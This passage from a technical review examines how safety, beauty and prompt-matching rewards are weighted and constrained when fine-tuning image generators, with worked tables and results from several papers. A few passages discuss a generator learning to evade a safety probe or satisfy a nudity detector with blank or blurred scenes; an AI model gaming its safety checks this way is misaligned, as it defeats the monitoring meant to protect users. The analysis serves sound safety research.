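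Han and Lee's method has to run its probe and controller every time the generator makes a picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture takes 2.05 seconds with nine checkpoints and 4.35 seconds with 49, so each checkpoint adds roughly 0.06 seconds. They give no time for the uncontrolled generator, but at that rate nine checkpoints would add about half a second. Vysotskyi and colleagues can discard their critic after training and merge the LoRA weights into the denoiser, which then runs as fast as before.

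The controller can leave a harmless picture almost untouched by setting its strength near zero, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights used for every picture, as the loss of unrelated objects shows. The controller suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers. If users download the model, they can run it without the controller, while fine-tuning merged into the weights is harder to undo.

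No published run seems to have combined the two ideas by fine-tuning a generator on step-by-step gains from a safety probe. The main worry in doing so would be the probe's accuracy. When Han and Lee tested the probe on pictures steered by the trained controller, its AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the controller has only one number to adjust at each checkpoint. When they optimised small changes to the latent to defeat the probe and the controller together, the AUROC fell to 0.83 and the probe missed 17% of unsafe examples. A generator with millions of trainable weights would have far more ways than the controller to find such mistakes, and training would reward it for finding them at every checkpoint.

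## What happens when safety, beauty and prompt-matching scores are added together?

A generator can earn a perfect safety score for any prompt by drawing an empty room, so most trainers add a score for prompt matching, and some also add one for beauty. They usually combine the scores in a weighted sum:

$$r(x,c)=w_a\,A(x)+w_m\,M(x,c)-w_u\,U(x)$$

Here $A$ is the picture's aesthetic score, $M$ measures how well the picture matches the prompt $c$, and $U$ is the detector's unsafe score. Each weight $w$ sets how much one point of its score changes the reward.

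Safety and prompt matching conflict whenever the prompt asks for something unsafe. The picture that best matches "a nude person on a beach" shows nudity, so $M$ and $U$ rise together. *SafeDiffusion-R1* calls this a fundamental conflict, because rewarding quality and prompt matching on unsafe prompts trains the model to draw unsafe pictures more faithfully. Beauty does not inherently conflict with safety, but training compares only a handful of pictures at a time, and the most attractive of them may happen to be unsafe.

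### What a weight of 1 means

A weight can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the score it multiplies. On the sexual prompts in I2P, ShieldDiff's CLIP score was 1.23 points lower than the original model's on the scale that multiplies CLIP's cosine by 100, or 0.0123 lower on the cosine's own scale. An unsafe score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1. If both weights were 1, this CLIP loss would outweigh the complete removal of nudity on the larger scale but have little effect on the smaller one. Han and colleagues don't say which scale ShieldDiff's reward uses, so even if they had published the weight, readers would need their code to interpret it.

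When scores are added together, the spread of each score matters much more than its general level, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Yu, Cui and Liu (2025), in *Smart-GRPO*, scored pictures from five versions of image generators with an aesthetic predictor and with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The average aesthetic scores ran from 5.60 to 6.24, and the average ImageReward scores from −0.03 to 0.86. A constant 5 or 6 points of aesthetic score has no effect once the mean is subtracted, and the five averages differ more on ImageReward. Averages for whole models are only a rough guide, because the relevant spread is how much each score varies among pictures for the same prompt.

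Here is an invented group of four pictures, with the reward $A-w\,U$ for three values of $w$:

| Image | Aesthetic score | Unsafe score | Reward, $w=1$ | Reward, $w=1.5$ | Reward, $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0.90 | 5.50 | 5.05 | 3.70 |
| B | 5.9 | 0.80 | 5.10 | 4.70 | 3.50 |
| C | 5.2 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.90 |
| D | 4.9 | 0.05 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.75 |

With $w=1$, the unsafe image A ranks first, so training makes images like it more likely. At $w=1.5$, A ties with the safe image C. Both safe images rank above both unsafe ones once $w$ exceeds about 1.76. At $w=3$, the GRPO advantages are −0.83 and −1.15 for the unsafe images and +1.11 and +0.87 for the safe ones. If the aesthetic predictor gave scores from 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 10, A and C would already tie at $w=0.15$, and a weight of 1 would be more than enough.

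Han and Lee's reward is close to the first case. They score the finished picture as $A-U+0.5M$ and mention no rescaling of the aesthetic score. If they used the raw score, one aesthetic point counts as much as the whole range of the unsafe score. Their controller is also rewarded for lowering the unsafe score during denoising, with a weight between 0.1 and 1.0 that depends on when the score falls. This brings the total weight on safety to roughly between 1.1 and 2. In the invented group, picture A would still beat picture C if the unsafe score fell early, but not if it fell late. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because the controller can only make small changes to a picture and may rarely change its aesthetic score by a whole point.

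The same arithmetic suggests that their prompt-matching term has very little effect on the total score. The CLIP scores of all the methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 lie between 0.25 and 0.33. Half of that range is 0.04, which a change of 0.04 aesthetic points would offset.

### Normalising each score before adding

A trainer can try to remove the problem of scale by standardising each type of score within the group before adding them. This means subtracting the group's mean for that score and dividing by its standard deviation. The table below shows this calculation with equal weights for the same four images, then again with unsafe scores that are all close to zero.

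| Image | Aesthetic score | Unsafe score, mixed group | Standardised sum | Unsafe score, all-safe group | Standardised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0.90 | +0.24 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| B | 5.9 | 0.80 | −0.36 | 0.03 | +0.06 |
| C | 5.2 | 0.10 | +0.25 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| D | 4.9 | 0.05 | −0.13 | 0.01 | +0.15 |

In the mixed group, C scores only slightly higher than A, and A still gets a positive value although it is the most unsafe of the four. Weighting the standardised scores equally still implies a particular relative weight between the raw scores, equal to the ratio of their standard deviations. Here that ratio is $0.587/0.390$, or about 1.5, which is almost exactly the weight at which A and C tied. Doubling the weight on the standardised unsafe score puts both safe images clearly ahead, at +1.18 and +0.93.

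In the all-safe group, the difference between 0.01 and 0.04 wouldn't matter to anyone looking at the pictures. Standardising makes it as large as the difference in beauty, and D, the least attractive image, ranks first. The exchange rate has risen from 1.5 to about 53. With a fixed weight of 3 on the raw scores, the order would follow beauty.

One way to avoid this is to raise every unsafe score below, say, 0.1 to 0.1 before standardising. The all-safe group then has four identical unsafe scores, which contribute nothing, while the mixed group hardly changes. A yes-or-no safety verdict has the same effect, but it ignores partial progress.

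Normalising first has become a recognised variant of GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a different team from the one behind Flow-GRPO, apply the usual GRPO formula to each reward separately and add the resulting advantages $A_k$ with weights:

$$A_{\text{sum}}=\sum_k w_k A_k$$

The sums are then standardised again over the whole batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this last step, training sometimes failed to converge.

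The argument for GDPO starts with a group of two pictures and two rewards, each 0 or 1. Suppose one picture fails on both safety and prompt matching, while the other passes either on safety alone, for a total of 1, or on both, for a total of 2. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. GDPO normalizes each reward before adding, which gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, so a picture that passes on both provides a stronger training signal.

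*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, uses GDPO because the reward with the highest variance can dominate a sum even if the others have sizeable weights. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding scores before normalising them gives the same advantage to any two combinations with the same total, while normalising each score first generally does not. *APE* (2026) is the closest of the three to image generation. It uses GDPO when a vision-language model scores several aspects of a picture, but it trains a model that rewrites prompts and keeps the generator fixed.

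*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes Multi-GRPO, a method for training generators themselves that also normalises each reward's advantages separately before adding them. The survey lists aesthetics, text consistency and safety as examples of rewards that could be combined, but this does not show that anyone tested Multi-GRPO on safety.

The proof in *BalCapRL* doesn't settle which method is better. A weighted sum defines which combinations of scores are equally good. If a trainer believes that 1.5 aesthetic points make up for one point of unsafe score, two pictures with the same total should get the same advantage. Normalising each score before adding them replaces that chosen trade-off with one that changes from prompt to prompt.

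If verdicts are yes-or-no and a share $p$ of the group passes, the standardised gap between a pass and a fail is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap is 2 when half the pictures pass and about 3 when one in eight does. So if one picture in eight is safe and half match the prompt, safety counts one and a half times as much as matching, even with equal weights. This suits hard prompts, where safe pictures are rare and valuable, but it also gives extra weight to a single false alarm in a group of safe pictures.

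GDPO can't resolve a direct conflict between two scores, either. Suppose an explicit prompt produces three pictures, two that match it but are unsafe and one that is safe but doesn't match. The matching scores are 1, 1 and 0, the safety scores are 0, 0 and 1, and every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues cite this pattern as one where GDPO provides non-zero advantages, but that is true only for each reward separately. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for matching and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for safety, which cancel exactly when the weights are equal. Training favours the safe picture only if safety has more weight than matching, and that works with GRPO too.

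The experimental support for GDPO comes from language models. When a small model was trained to call software tools, its accuracy over five runs averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The accuracy reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so some of GDPO's advantage may come from giving the format a larger effective weight. A GRPO run with a higher format weight would test this. Summing the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation did not work as an alternative, because that model never learned the format.

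### When the easier reward wins

Even when rewards are well scaled, changing their weights may not change what a model prioritizes. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments), each either 0 or 1. Under either method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, and its correctness fell at first. For a larger model, they kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made almost no difference to how often answers exceeded the limit. At 0.25, the model clearly exceeded it more often on the harder problems.

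Safety could easily have the same effect here as brevity. A model can satisfy a nudity detector more easily by drawing a blurred or empty scene than by drawing a clothed person in the requested setting. If so, halving the safety weight might not restore the lost detail. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on an image generator.

Liu and colleagues got better results when they made one reward depend on another, giving the model credit for a short answer only if it was also correct. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model was right 55.4% of the time but exceeded the limit on 86% of its answers. With the conditional reward, changing the weight on length also had a steady effect. Under GRPO, making the reward conditional raised accuracy from 50.2%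 to 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over the limit.

For an image generator, the result depends on which reward is conditional on the other. The table shows three pictures for an explicit prompt. Each score is yes or no, and the matching test is loose enough that the picture of a clothed person passes.

| Picture | Matches | Safe | Plain sum | Matching counts only if safe | Safety counts only if matching |
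|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clothed person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mosaic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The image of the clothed person scores highest in every version. The plain sum gives the nude person and the mosaic the same low score, while each form of conditioning gives one of them the lowest score. A trainer whose priority is safety would count the prompt-matching and beauty scores only if the image is safe.

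Adding the scores together also causes a problem when every picture in a group is unsafe. A yes-or-no safety reward alone gives such a group no signal, as explained earlier. Once prompt-matching and beauty scores are added, only they distinguish the pictures, so training moves towards the most faithful unsafe one. Counting those scores only for safe pictures prevents this, because the group then gives no signal again. Another remedy is to score how unsafe each picture is on a continuous scale.

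A gentler option is to cap the prompt-matching score, as Wu and colleagues did when they trained their prompt rewriter, POSI. In the invented ShieldDiff example, the CLIP scores were 0.32 for a nude person, 0.27 for a clothed person and 0.18 for a mosaic, and a large enough weight on CLIP put the nude person first. A cap of 0.27 gives the nude and clothed people the same CLIP score. The clothed person then comes first whatever the weight, because that picture is safe and matches the prompt better than the mosaic. The cap is hard to choose because the score that a good safe picture can reach varies by prompt. If the cap is too high, an unsafe picture can come first again, and if it is below the mosaic's score, the model earns nothing for matching the prompt better than the mosaic does.

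### Mixing harmless and unsafe prompts

The mix of training prompts acts as another weight. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so every prompt whose pictures differ in reward has about the same influence, however much they differ. *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives this as a reason to use GRPO. It argues that rewards for unsafe prompts tend to be larger and more variable than those for harmless ones, so ordinary policy-gradient updates would overcorrect and damage unrelated concepts.

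But if every prompt has the same influence, the share of training that goes to safety depends on the number of prompts of each kind. In the main run of *SafeDiffusion-R1*, roughly one update in five came from an unsafe prompt. Doubling the number of unsafe prompts would act much like raising the safety weight. Han and Lee instead used 1,400 prompts from I2P (200 for each kind of content) and 1,400 captions from COCO. They train their controller with PPO and a learned critic, which does not equalise prompts in the same way, so the two mixtures aren't directly comparable.

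Nearly every picture generated from a harmless prompt is safe, so the safety score barely varies and the scores for beauty and prompt-matching decide the outcome. Training on harmless prompts helps preserve the model's ordinary drawing ability, but it may be less essential if the reward for unsafe prompts also favors good pictures. Training on nudity prompts alone, with the shifted text as the target, did not noticeably harm composition.

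Another run in *SafeDiffusion-R1* replaced the nudity prompts with more than 30,000 safety prompts that also covered harassment, shocking content and other harms. It reached 48.8% on GenEval, one point more than the main model, with a nudity rate of 0.5%, which the paper calls its best tradeoff. The paper's description suggests that this run included no GenEval-style prompts. If so, these models' improvement on GenEval can't come only from training on similar prompts. The two runs differ in both the number and the variety of prompts, so comparing them doesn't show which helped.

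Another option is to apply the safety term only to unsafe prompts, as one version of the rule in *SafeDiffusion-R1* does. This prevents false alarms on harmless prompts and removes the inflated differences between equally safe pictures. However, it requires a way to decide which prompts are unsafe. A text classifier is a poor choice because most I2P prompts sound harmless, so the term would be off for most of the prompts where it is needed.

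The pictures a prompt produces are a better guide than its wording to whether it needs the safety term. Before training, a developer could generate a few pictures per prompt with the original model and turn on the safety term for any prompt where a detector flags a picture. The detector's errors would still affect this decision, but checking the pictures can catch a harmless-sounding prompt that produces gore. The developer would need to repeat the check periodically during training, because some prompts may start producing unsafe pictures only then.

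### What the quality terms protect

Two studies tested what happens without the terms for quality. Han and colleagues report that ShieldDiff loses quality and prompt matching without its CLIP term, but they support this only with example pictures and give no figures for nudity, CLIP score or FID. The examples show the direction of the effect but not its size, and readers can't tell whether the CLIP term reduced safety.

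Han and Lee removed the whole reward for the finished picture and trained the controller only on the rewards it receives during denoising. They also tested a version with the full reward but without the mask, which normally limits the intervention to changes that both the user's prompt and the unsafe text call for.

| Version | Inappropriate, I2P | Inappropriate, adversarial | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
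| Full method | 0.19 | 0.17 | 15.76 | 0.31 |
| No reward for the finished picture | 0.22 | 0.19 | 18.43 | 0.27 |
| No mask | 0.23 | 0.20 | 17.84 | 0.27 |

Removing the final reward raised FID by 2.7 points and lowered the CLIP score by 0.04. The controller stayed almost as safe, even though the final reward had included a penalty for unsafe content. This is probably because the controller was still rewarded during denoising for lowering the unsafe score, and no longer had to balance that against an aesthetic score. With 647 prompts, a difference between 0.19 and 0.22 could also be due to chance.

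Han and Lee conclude that the aesthetic and prompt-matching terms are essential for preventing a collapse in quality. Their experiment removed both at once, together with the final safety penalty, so it can't show how much each one matters. Since the CLIP term adds so little to their total reward, the aesthetic score probably did most to prevent the collapse. It is also unclear whether the CLIP scores in the table come from harmless or unsafe prompts. If the prompts were unsafe, the scores could have fallen partly because the pictures left out unsafe content described in the prompts, although the slightly higher share of inappropriate pictures makes that less likely.

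The version without the mask had the complete reward, but its pictures were still nearly as bad on FID and equally bad on CLIP score, which suggests that a quality reward isn't enough by itself. Limiting what the controller can change seems to protect quality about as much as rewarding quality does.

Neither study tried a range of weights. Han and Lee used weights of 1 for beauty, 1 for safety and 0.5 for prompt matching, and Han and colleagues don't publish theirs. *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives its steering strength, which acts as a safety weight, but no nudity rates for other values. So each paper reports only one point on the tradeoff between safety and quality. A method that looks safer than another may have used a larger safety weight, and no one has published the results across different weights needed to check this.

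### Safety judgements inside preference scores

Many trainers replace separate scores for beauty and prompt-matching with a model of human preferences. The people whose comparisons train this model may also mark down offensive pictures, in which case the preference score already includes safety. Yu and colleagues describe ImageReward as trained to evaluate prompt alignment, visual fidelity and harmlessness. Adding a safety detector's penalty to such a score would count safety twice.

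A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the preference score is $P=Q-kU$, where $Q$ is quality in every other respect and $k$ is the hidden weight on safety. Subtracting an explicit penalty gives

$$P-wU=Q-(k+w)\,U$$

The total safety weight is then $k+w$. A trainer could reduce $w$ to compensate for counting safety twice, but would need to know $k$ to set the total correctly. Because $k$ changes with the choice of preference model, two runs with the same published $w$ could push towards safety with quite different strength.

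It is hard to say how large $k$ is for ImageReward. *SafeDiffusion-R1* cites a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues, probably the one that introduced ImageReward, as an example of excluding explicit content when training a reward model. Annotators may still have judged harmlessness, but on mostly mild pictures, which would leave the model with little basis for scoring explicit ones. It might then assess safety reasonably for a slightly violent picture but almost arbitrarily for pornography.

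For other preference models, $k$ may well be negative. When Chen and colleagues tested judges, PickScore and plain CLIP score rated the less safe picture higher more often than the safer one. Without an explicit penalty, a reward built on either of them favours unsafe pictures on such prompts, so the penalty has to outweigh that preference before the total reward favours safer ones.

A trainer can estimate $k$ before training by generating several pictures for each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them with both the preference model and the detector, and measuring how the preference score changes with the unsafe score among pictures for the same prompt. An unsafe picture may also match its prompt better, which can distort the estimate. The trainer should estimate $k$ separately for explicit and harmless prompts.

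An aesthetic predictor can also work against safety, because it gives higher scores to artworks, on which nudity detectors are least reliable. The detector can miss a painted nude that scores well on beauty, and if the prompt is explicit, the picture also matches the text. All three terms would then reward it, and a larger safety weight wouldn't help, because the detector gives the picture a low unsafe score.

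## Can safety be a limit instead of one more term in the sum?

A developer can hardly know in advance that one point of unsafe score should cost 1.76 points of beauty. The same developer may well know that no more than 5% of the pictures should be unsafe. Constrained training starts from that second number. Let $Q$ be the quality score (beauty, prompt matching or both), $U$ the detector's unsafe score and $\varepsilon$ the limit. The problem is then

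$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(x,c)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[U(x)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

The averages run over the training prompts and the pictures the model generates for them. If $U$ is a yes-or-no verdict, its average is the share of flagged pictures, so $\varepsilon=0.05$ allows one in twenty. If $U$ is a confidence, the limit is harder to interpret, because an average of 0.05 could mean one picture in twenty with a confidence of 1 and the rest with 0, or every picture with a confidence of 0.05.

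### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual way to handle such a limit is to charge for breaking it, at a price $\lambda\ge0$ called the Lagrange multiplier. This gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[Q]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[U]-\varepsilon\right)$$

Suppose an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to minimize $L$. If the model breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the model meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $L=\mathbb{E}[Q]$. So the model with the highest $L$ against this opponent is the one with the highest $\mathbb{E}[Q]$ among those that meet the limit.

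Training imitates the contest by alternating between the two players. It improves the model for a while with $\lambda$ fixed, then takes a step on $\lambda$ that lowers $L$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(\mathbb{E}[U]-\varepsilon)$, so the step is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat U-\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\hat U$ is the average unsafe score in recent pictures and $\eta$ is the step size. While $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda\varepsilon$ is a constant, so the model simply trains on the reward $Q-\lambda U$. This is the weighted sum again, but measurements now set the weight.

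Here are three updates with a limit of 0.05, a step size of 5 and a starting weight of 1. The unsafe shares are invented.

| Round | Unsafe share | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 5 × (0.25 − 0.05) = +1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 5 × (0.11 − 0.05) = +0.30 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 5 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.10 | 2.20 |

In the earlier invented group of four pictures, a weight of 1 ranked the most unsafe picture first, while a weight of 2 ranks both safe pictures above both unsafe ones. In round 3 the model is safer than the limit requires, so the weight falls and beauty counts for a little more. If the process settles, either the unsafe share equals the limit or the weight is zero because the model meets the limit without a penalty.

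The final weight also shows how fast $Q$ would rise if the limit were relaxed. If the weight settles at 2.2 and $Q$ is measured in aesthetic points, relaxing the limit from 5% to 6% would gain about 0.022 points. A developer who saw such a small gain would probably tighten the limit instead.

The best record of how a multiplier behaves with a safety score comes from a model that writes text. In *Safety as a Budget*, Bo Han (2026) used GRPO to train a small vision-language model to decline harmful requests, with a limit on the average harm score of its answers. Under a limit of 0.20, the multiplier rose to 0.98 and returned to zero by step 53. Under a limit of 0.10, it rose to 2.0 and then eased to about 1.4. Under a limit of 0.05, it was still rising, at about 3.8, when training stopped at step 80, and the harm score had only fallen to 0.09. On held-out prompts, 12.2% of answers were harmful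 without a limit, 12.0% with a limit of 0.20, 7.6% with 0.10 and 6.5% with 0.05.

So a short run may not meet the limit. Results also varied with the random seed. Bo Han repeated the experiment at the 0.10 limit with three seeds, and harm fell by about five percentage points in two runs but only from 10.0% to 9.8% in the third.

Copying the constrained run's final weight into an ordinary run didn't work either. With the weight fixed at that value, 1.42, harm was 12.0%, about the same as with no penalty. With the weight fixed at 2, the constrained run's peak, harm was 8.1%, close to the constrained run's result. These are single runs, but they suggest that the high weight early in training caused much of the constrained run's reduction in harm.

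### How GRPO and the detector can defeat the limit

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the multiplier $\lambda$. On harmful prompts, Bo Han's reward was $1-(1+\lambda)U$, so the factor $1+\lambda$ scaled both the differences between answers and the standard deviation. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with no benefit. Harm averaged 10.2% over three seeds, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without a limit.

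The reward for an image generator usually includes quality on every prompt, so $\lambda$ would still shift the balance between quality and safety. But once $\lambda U$ accounts for most of the reward differences within a group, the advantages are nearly those of $-U$ alone, and raising $\lambda$ further changes little.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another problem that arises with several limits. All the terms are divided by the same standard deviation, so raising one multiplier increases that standard deviation and shrinks the other terms' contributions. A badly broken limit on nudity could therefore weaken the penalty for gore. The paper standardises each score separately and then applies the multipliers, much as GDPO does with fixed weights. Another remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation at all.

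Standardising each score changes how much safety counts relative to beauty from prompt to prompt. This matters less under a limit, because the update keeps adjusting the safety weight until the raw average safety score matches $\varepsilon$.

With a limit, however, a constant detector error affects training. If a detector adds 0.1 to every picture's unsafe score, GRPO's group comparison doesn't change, but the comparison with the limit does. If the detector's average is too high by $b$ and the multiplier settles at a positive value, the true unsafe rate is held at $\varepsilon-b$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

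Bo Han had this problem with a second limit, on how often the model refused harmless requests. The limit was 0.10 and the scorer overstated refusals by 0.16, so the model would have needed a refusal rate of −6% to meet it. The multiplier kept rising although the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and the pressure against refusing also made it harder to reduce harm. He then labelled a few hundred training answers and fitted a correction that maps the scorer's outputs to observed rates. He used the corrected score for the limits and the penalty, and kept the raw score in the basic reward, where only the ranking matters. With this correction and separate standardisation, harm fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% with uncorrected scores.

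The same thing could easily happen with nudity. If a detector flags 8% of harmless pictures because of bare armpits, a limit of 5% would keep the weight rising until the model covered some of the armpits. With the same limit, a detector that has no false alarms but misses a third of the unsafe pictures would let the true rate of unsafe pictures settle at 7.5%. The developer could find either error by labelling a few hundred of the model's own pictures before training, and would need to repeat the check as the pictures change.

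### An average is not a guarantee

A 5% limit on the average rate of unsafe pictures doesn't control how they are spread across prompts. Suppose two prompts come up equally often, and the original model draws unsafe pictures 96% of the time for one and 10% of the time for the other. With equal quality scores, a yes-or-no detector and ideal training under a KL penalty, the safety term multiplies the odds of an unsafe picture by the same factor for both prompts. A factor of about 0.0046 brings the average to 5%, but the first prompt still produces unsafe pictures about 10% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the second.

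Harmless prompts can hide the problem further by lowering the average. If four-fifths of the training prompts are harmless and never produce an unsafe picture, a limit of 5% unsafe pictures on average allows 25% on the rest. A developer can avoid this with separate limits and multipliers for harmless prompts, sexual prompts, violent prompts and so on. A separate limit for every prompt would be stricter, but checking it would take far more pictures.

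*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) explains when an average is the right thing to limit. In a wireless network, interference can prevent any single setting from serving every user well enough, but the network can alternate between settings so that good service at one moment makes up for poor service at another. Safety is different, because a user who receives a gory picture gains nothing from the harmless ones other users receive. Limiting the average is mainly convenient for safety, because training can estimate the average and adjust one number in response. Enforcing a limit on every picture requires checking each one after it is generated, and that check can only be as reliable as its detector.

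Even the average is hard to measure when violations are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1%. A group of eight pictures contains no unsafe one 92% of the time, and otherwise the estimate jumps to at least 12.5%. A batch of 256 still contains no unsafe picture about 8% of the time, and its standard error of 0.6 percentage points is too large to distinguish reliably between 0.5% and 1.5%. Concluding with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 independent pictures without a single violation, and concluding that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

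A trainer can average over several rounds. Ten rounds of 256 pictures reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points, but the older pictures come from older versions of the model. The average therefore lags behind the current model, and the weight keeps rising for a while after the model has met the limit. A small step size $\eta$ also helps, since random errors in the estimates largely cancel over many updates.

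Even with better estimates, the penalty has no effect in most groups. At an unsafe rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight have a yes-or-no unsafe score of zero for every picture. The advantages in those groups depend only on beauty and prompt matching, no matter how large $\lambda$ is. Limits well below 1% would probably require extra training on the prompts that still fail.

### Constrained training of diffusion models

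Three papers from the University of Pennsylvania use multipliers to impose limits on diffusion models, and none of them tests unsafe images. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, put limits on the distance between the model and several chosen datasets. Their model has to imitate its main dataset, with distribution $q$, while staying within a set KL divergence of each additional one, $q^i$. They prove that the best solution is a mixture:

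$$p^*=\frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i\,q^i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

When the model is too far from a dataset, training raises that dataset's multiplier, which makes the model draw more from it. The experiments tested this on balancing classes that were rare in the training data and on adapting a trained model to new data without overfitting.

This version suits fairness better than safety because the multipliers in the mixture formula can add good data but can't remove bad data. If 10% of the main dataset is unsafe and the developer adds a dataset of safe pictures with $\lambda=4$, the main dataset makes up a fifth of the mixture, and 2% of the pictures are still unsafe. Removing the unsafe pictures from the main dataset would be simpler.

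A later paper comes closer to safety rewards. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, look for the model closest to the original one, $q$, whose average rewards all reach chosen levels:

$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r_i(x)]\ge b_i$$

With $r=-U$ and $b=-\varepsilon$, the problem is to find the smallest change to the generator that makes it safe enough. It needs no quality score, because staying close to the original protects quality. The solution is the original distribution reweighted by $e^{\sum_i\lambda_i r_i}$, the same form as the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Khalafi and colleagues prove that the method of multipliers finds this solution, provided that some model satisfies all the limits with a positive margin. The proof assumes that training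 can reach the best model for each set of multipliers, which a real run only approximates.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts naming simple animals, differentiating through the rewards as DRaFT does. They first rescaled each reward by its mean and standard deviation for the original model, so a level of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the original average. This makes very different scores easier to compare.

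Training on a preference model called MPS alone produced garish, over-sharpened pictures, so one experiment added limits on colour saturation and local contrast. With equal fixed weights, the diffusion model satisfied the saturation and contrast terms, but its preference score fell. With constraints, all three came close to their required levels. Another experiment used several aesthetic and preference scores. Training with equal weights neglected the hardest one, while constraints raised them all and kept the diffusion model closer to the original.

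Constraints did better in both comparisons, but equal weights are a weak baseline. Carefully chosen fixed weights might have done as well, though finding them would have taken more runs.

The multipliers also showed which limits were hard to meet. When Khalafi and colleagues raised the required levels for saturation and contrast from 0.25 to 1.0 in the MPS experiment, the multiplier for saturation rose from 0.08 to 1.20, and the KL divergence from the original model nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.33. They report that the model could usually satisfy levels up to 1.0 with minimal violation, but in a similar test with PickScore, the contrast reward appears to have missed its level of 1.0 by 0.66. The paper's printed multiplier update also has the opposite sign from the one its own Lagrangian implies, so anyone who implements it as printed would raise the weight when the model meets the requirement.

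Because the solution has a known form, it may be possible to find the multiplier before training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) takes this two-stage approach with language models. For an image generator, a developer could draw pictures from the original model, run the detector on them and calculate which $\lambda$ would bring the reweighted average down to the limit. With a yes-or-no detector and a single prompt whose pictures are unsafe with probability $u$, the answer is

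$$\lambda=\ln\frac{u\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-u)\,\varepsilon}$$

For a limit of 5%, this gives about 6.1 when 96% of the pictures are unsafe and about 0.75 when 10% are. Because of this eightfold difference, a fixed weight that works on one set of prompts may be far too high or too low on another. The calculation avoids having to adjust $\lambda$ back and forth during training, but it can't correct for a training run that falls short of the ideal.

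Hadou and colleagues instead adjust the multiplier while the model generates. At every denoising step, their sampler estimates the finished samples, averages the constraint over a batch that shares one multiplier, and updates the multiplier before the next step. The network takes the multiplier as an input, so one trained network can handle many limits. They tested the method on a synthetic mixture of Gaussians, wireless power allocation and investment portfolios, but not on images.

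Tightening a safety limit without retraining would be useful, but there are three obstacles. Early estimates of the finished picture are blurred, and detectors do badly on them. The training procedure also relies on a target distribution whose formula is known up to a constant, and no such formula is known for photographs. Finally, a request for a single picture provides no batch to average over.

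The closest experiment on text-to-image models is probably *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with a learned multiplier. Its "safety critic" predicts whether generation is heading towards memorisation, where the model reproduces a picture from its training data. The limit applies only to copying, so the result is weak evidence about limiting nudity or violence. Replacing that critic with one trained on a nudity detector seems a natural next experiment, but nobody appears to have published results from one.

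### Choosing the balance after training

A developer can also train several models and choose between safety and beauty later. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one copy of a model on each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the weights of the copies:

$$\theta=\sum_i a_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i=1$$

Adjusting the coefficients $a_i$ changes the balance without more training. This works only if the averaged network scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate networks' scores. That isn't guaranteed, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, but it often holds when fine-tuning has changed the copies' weights only a little.

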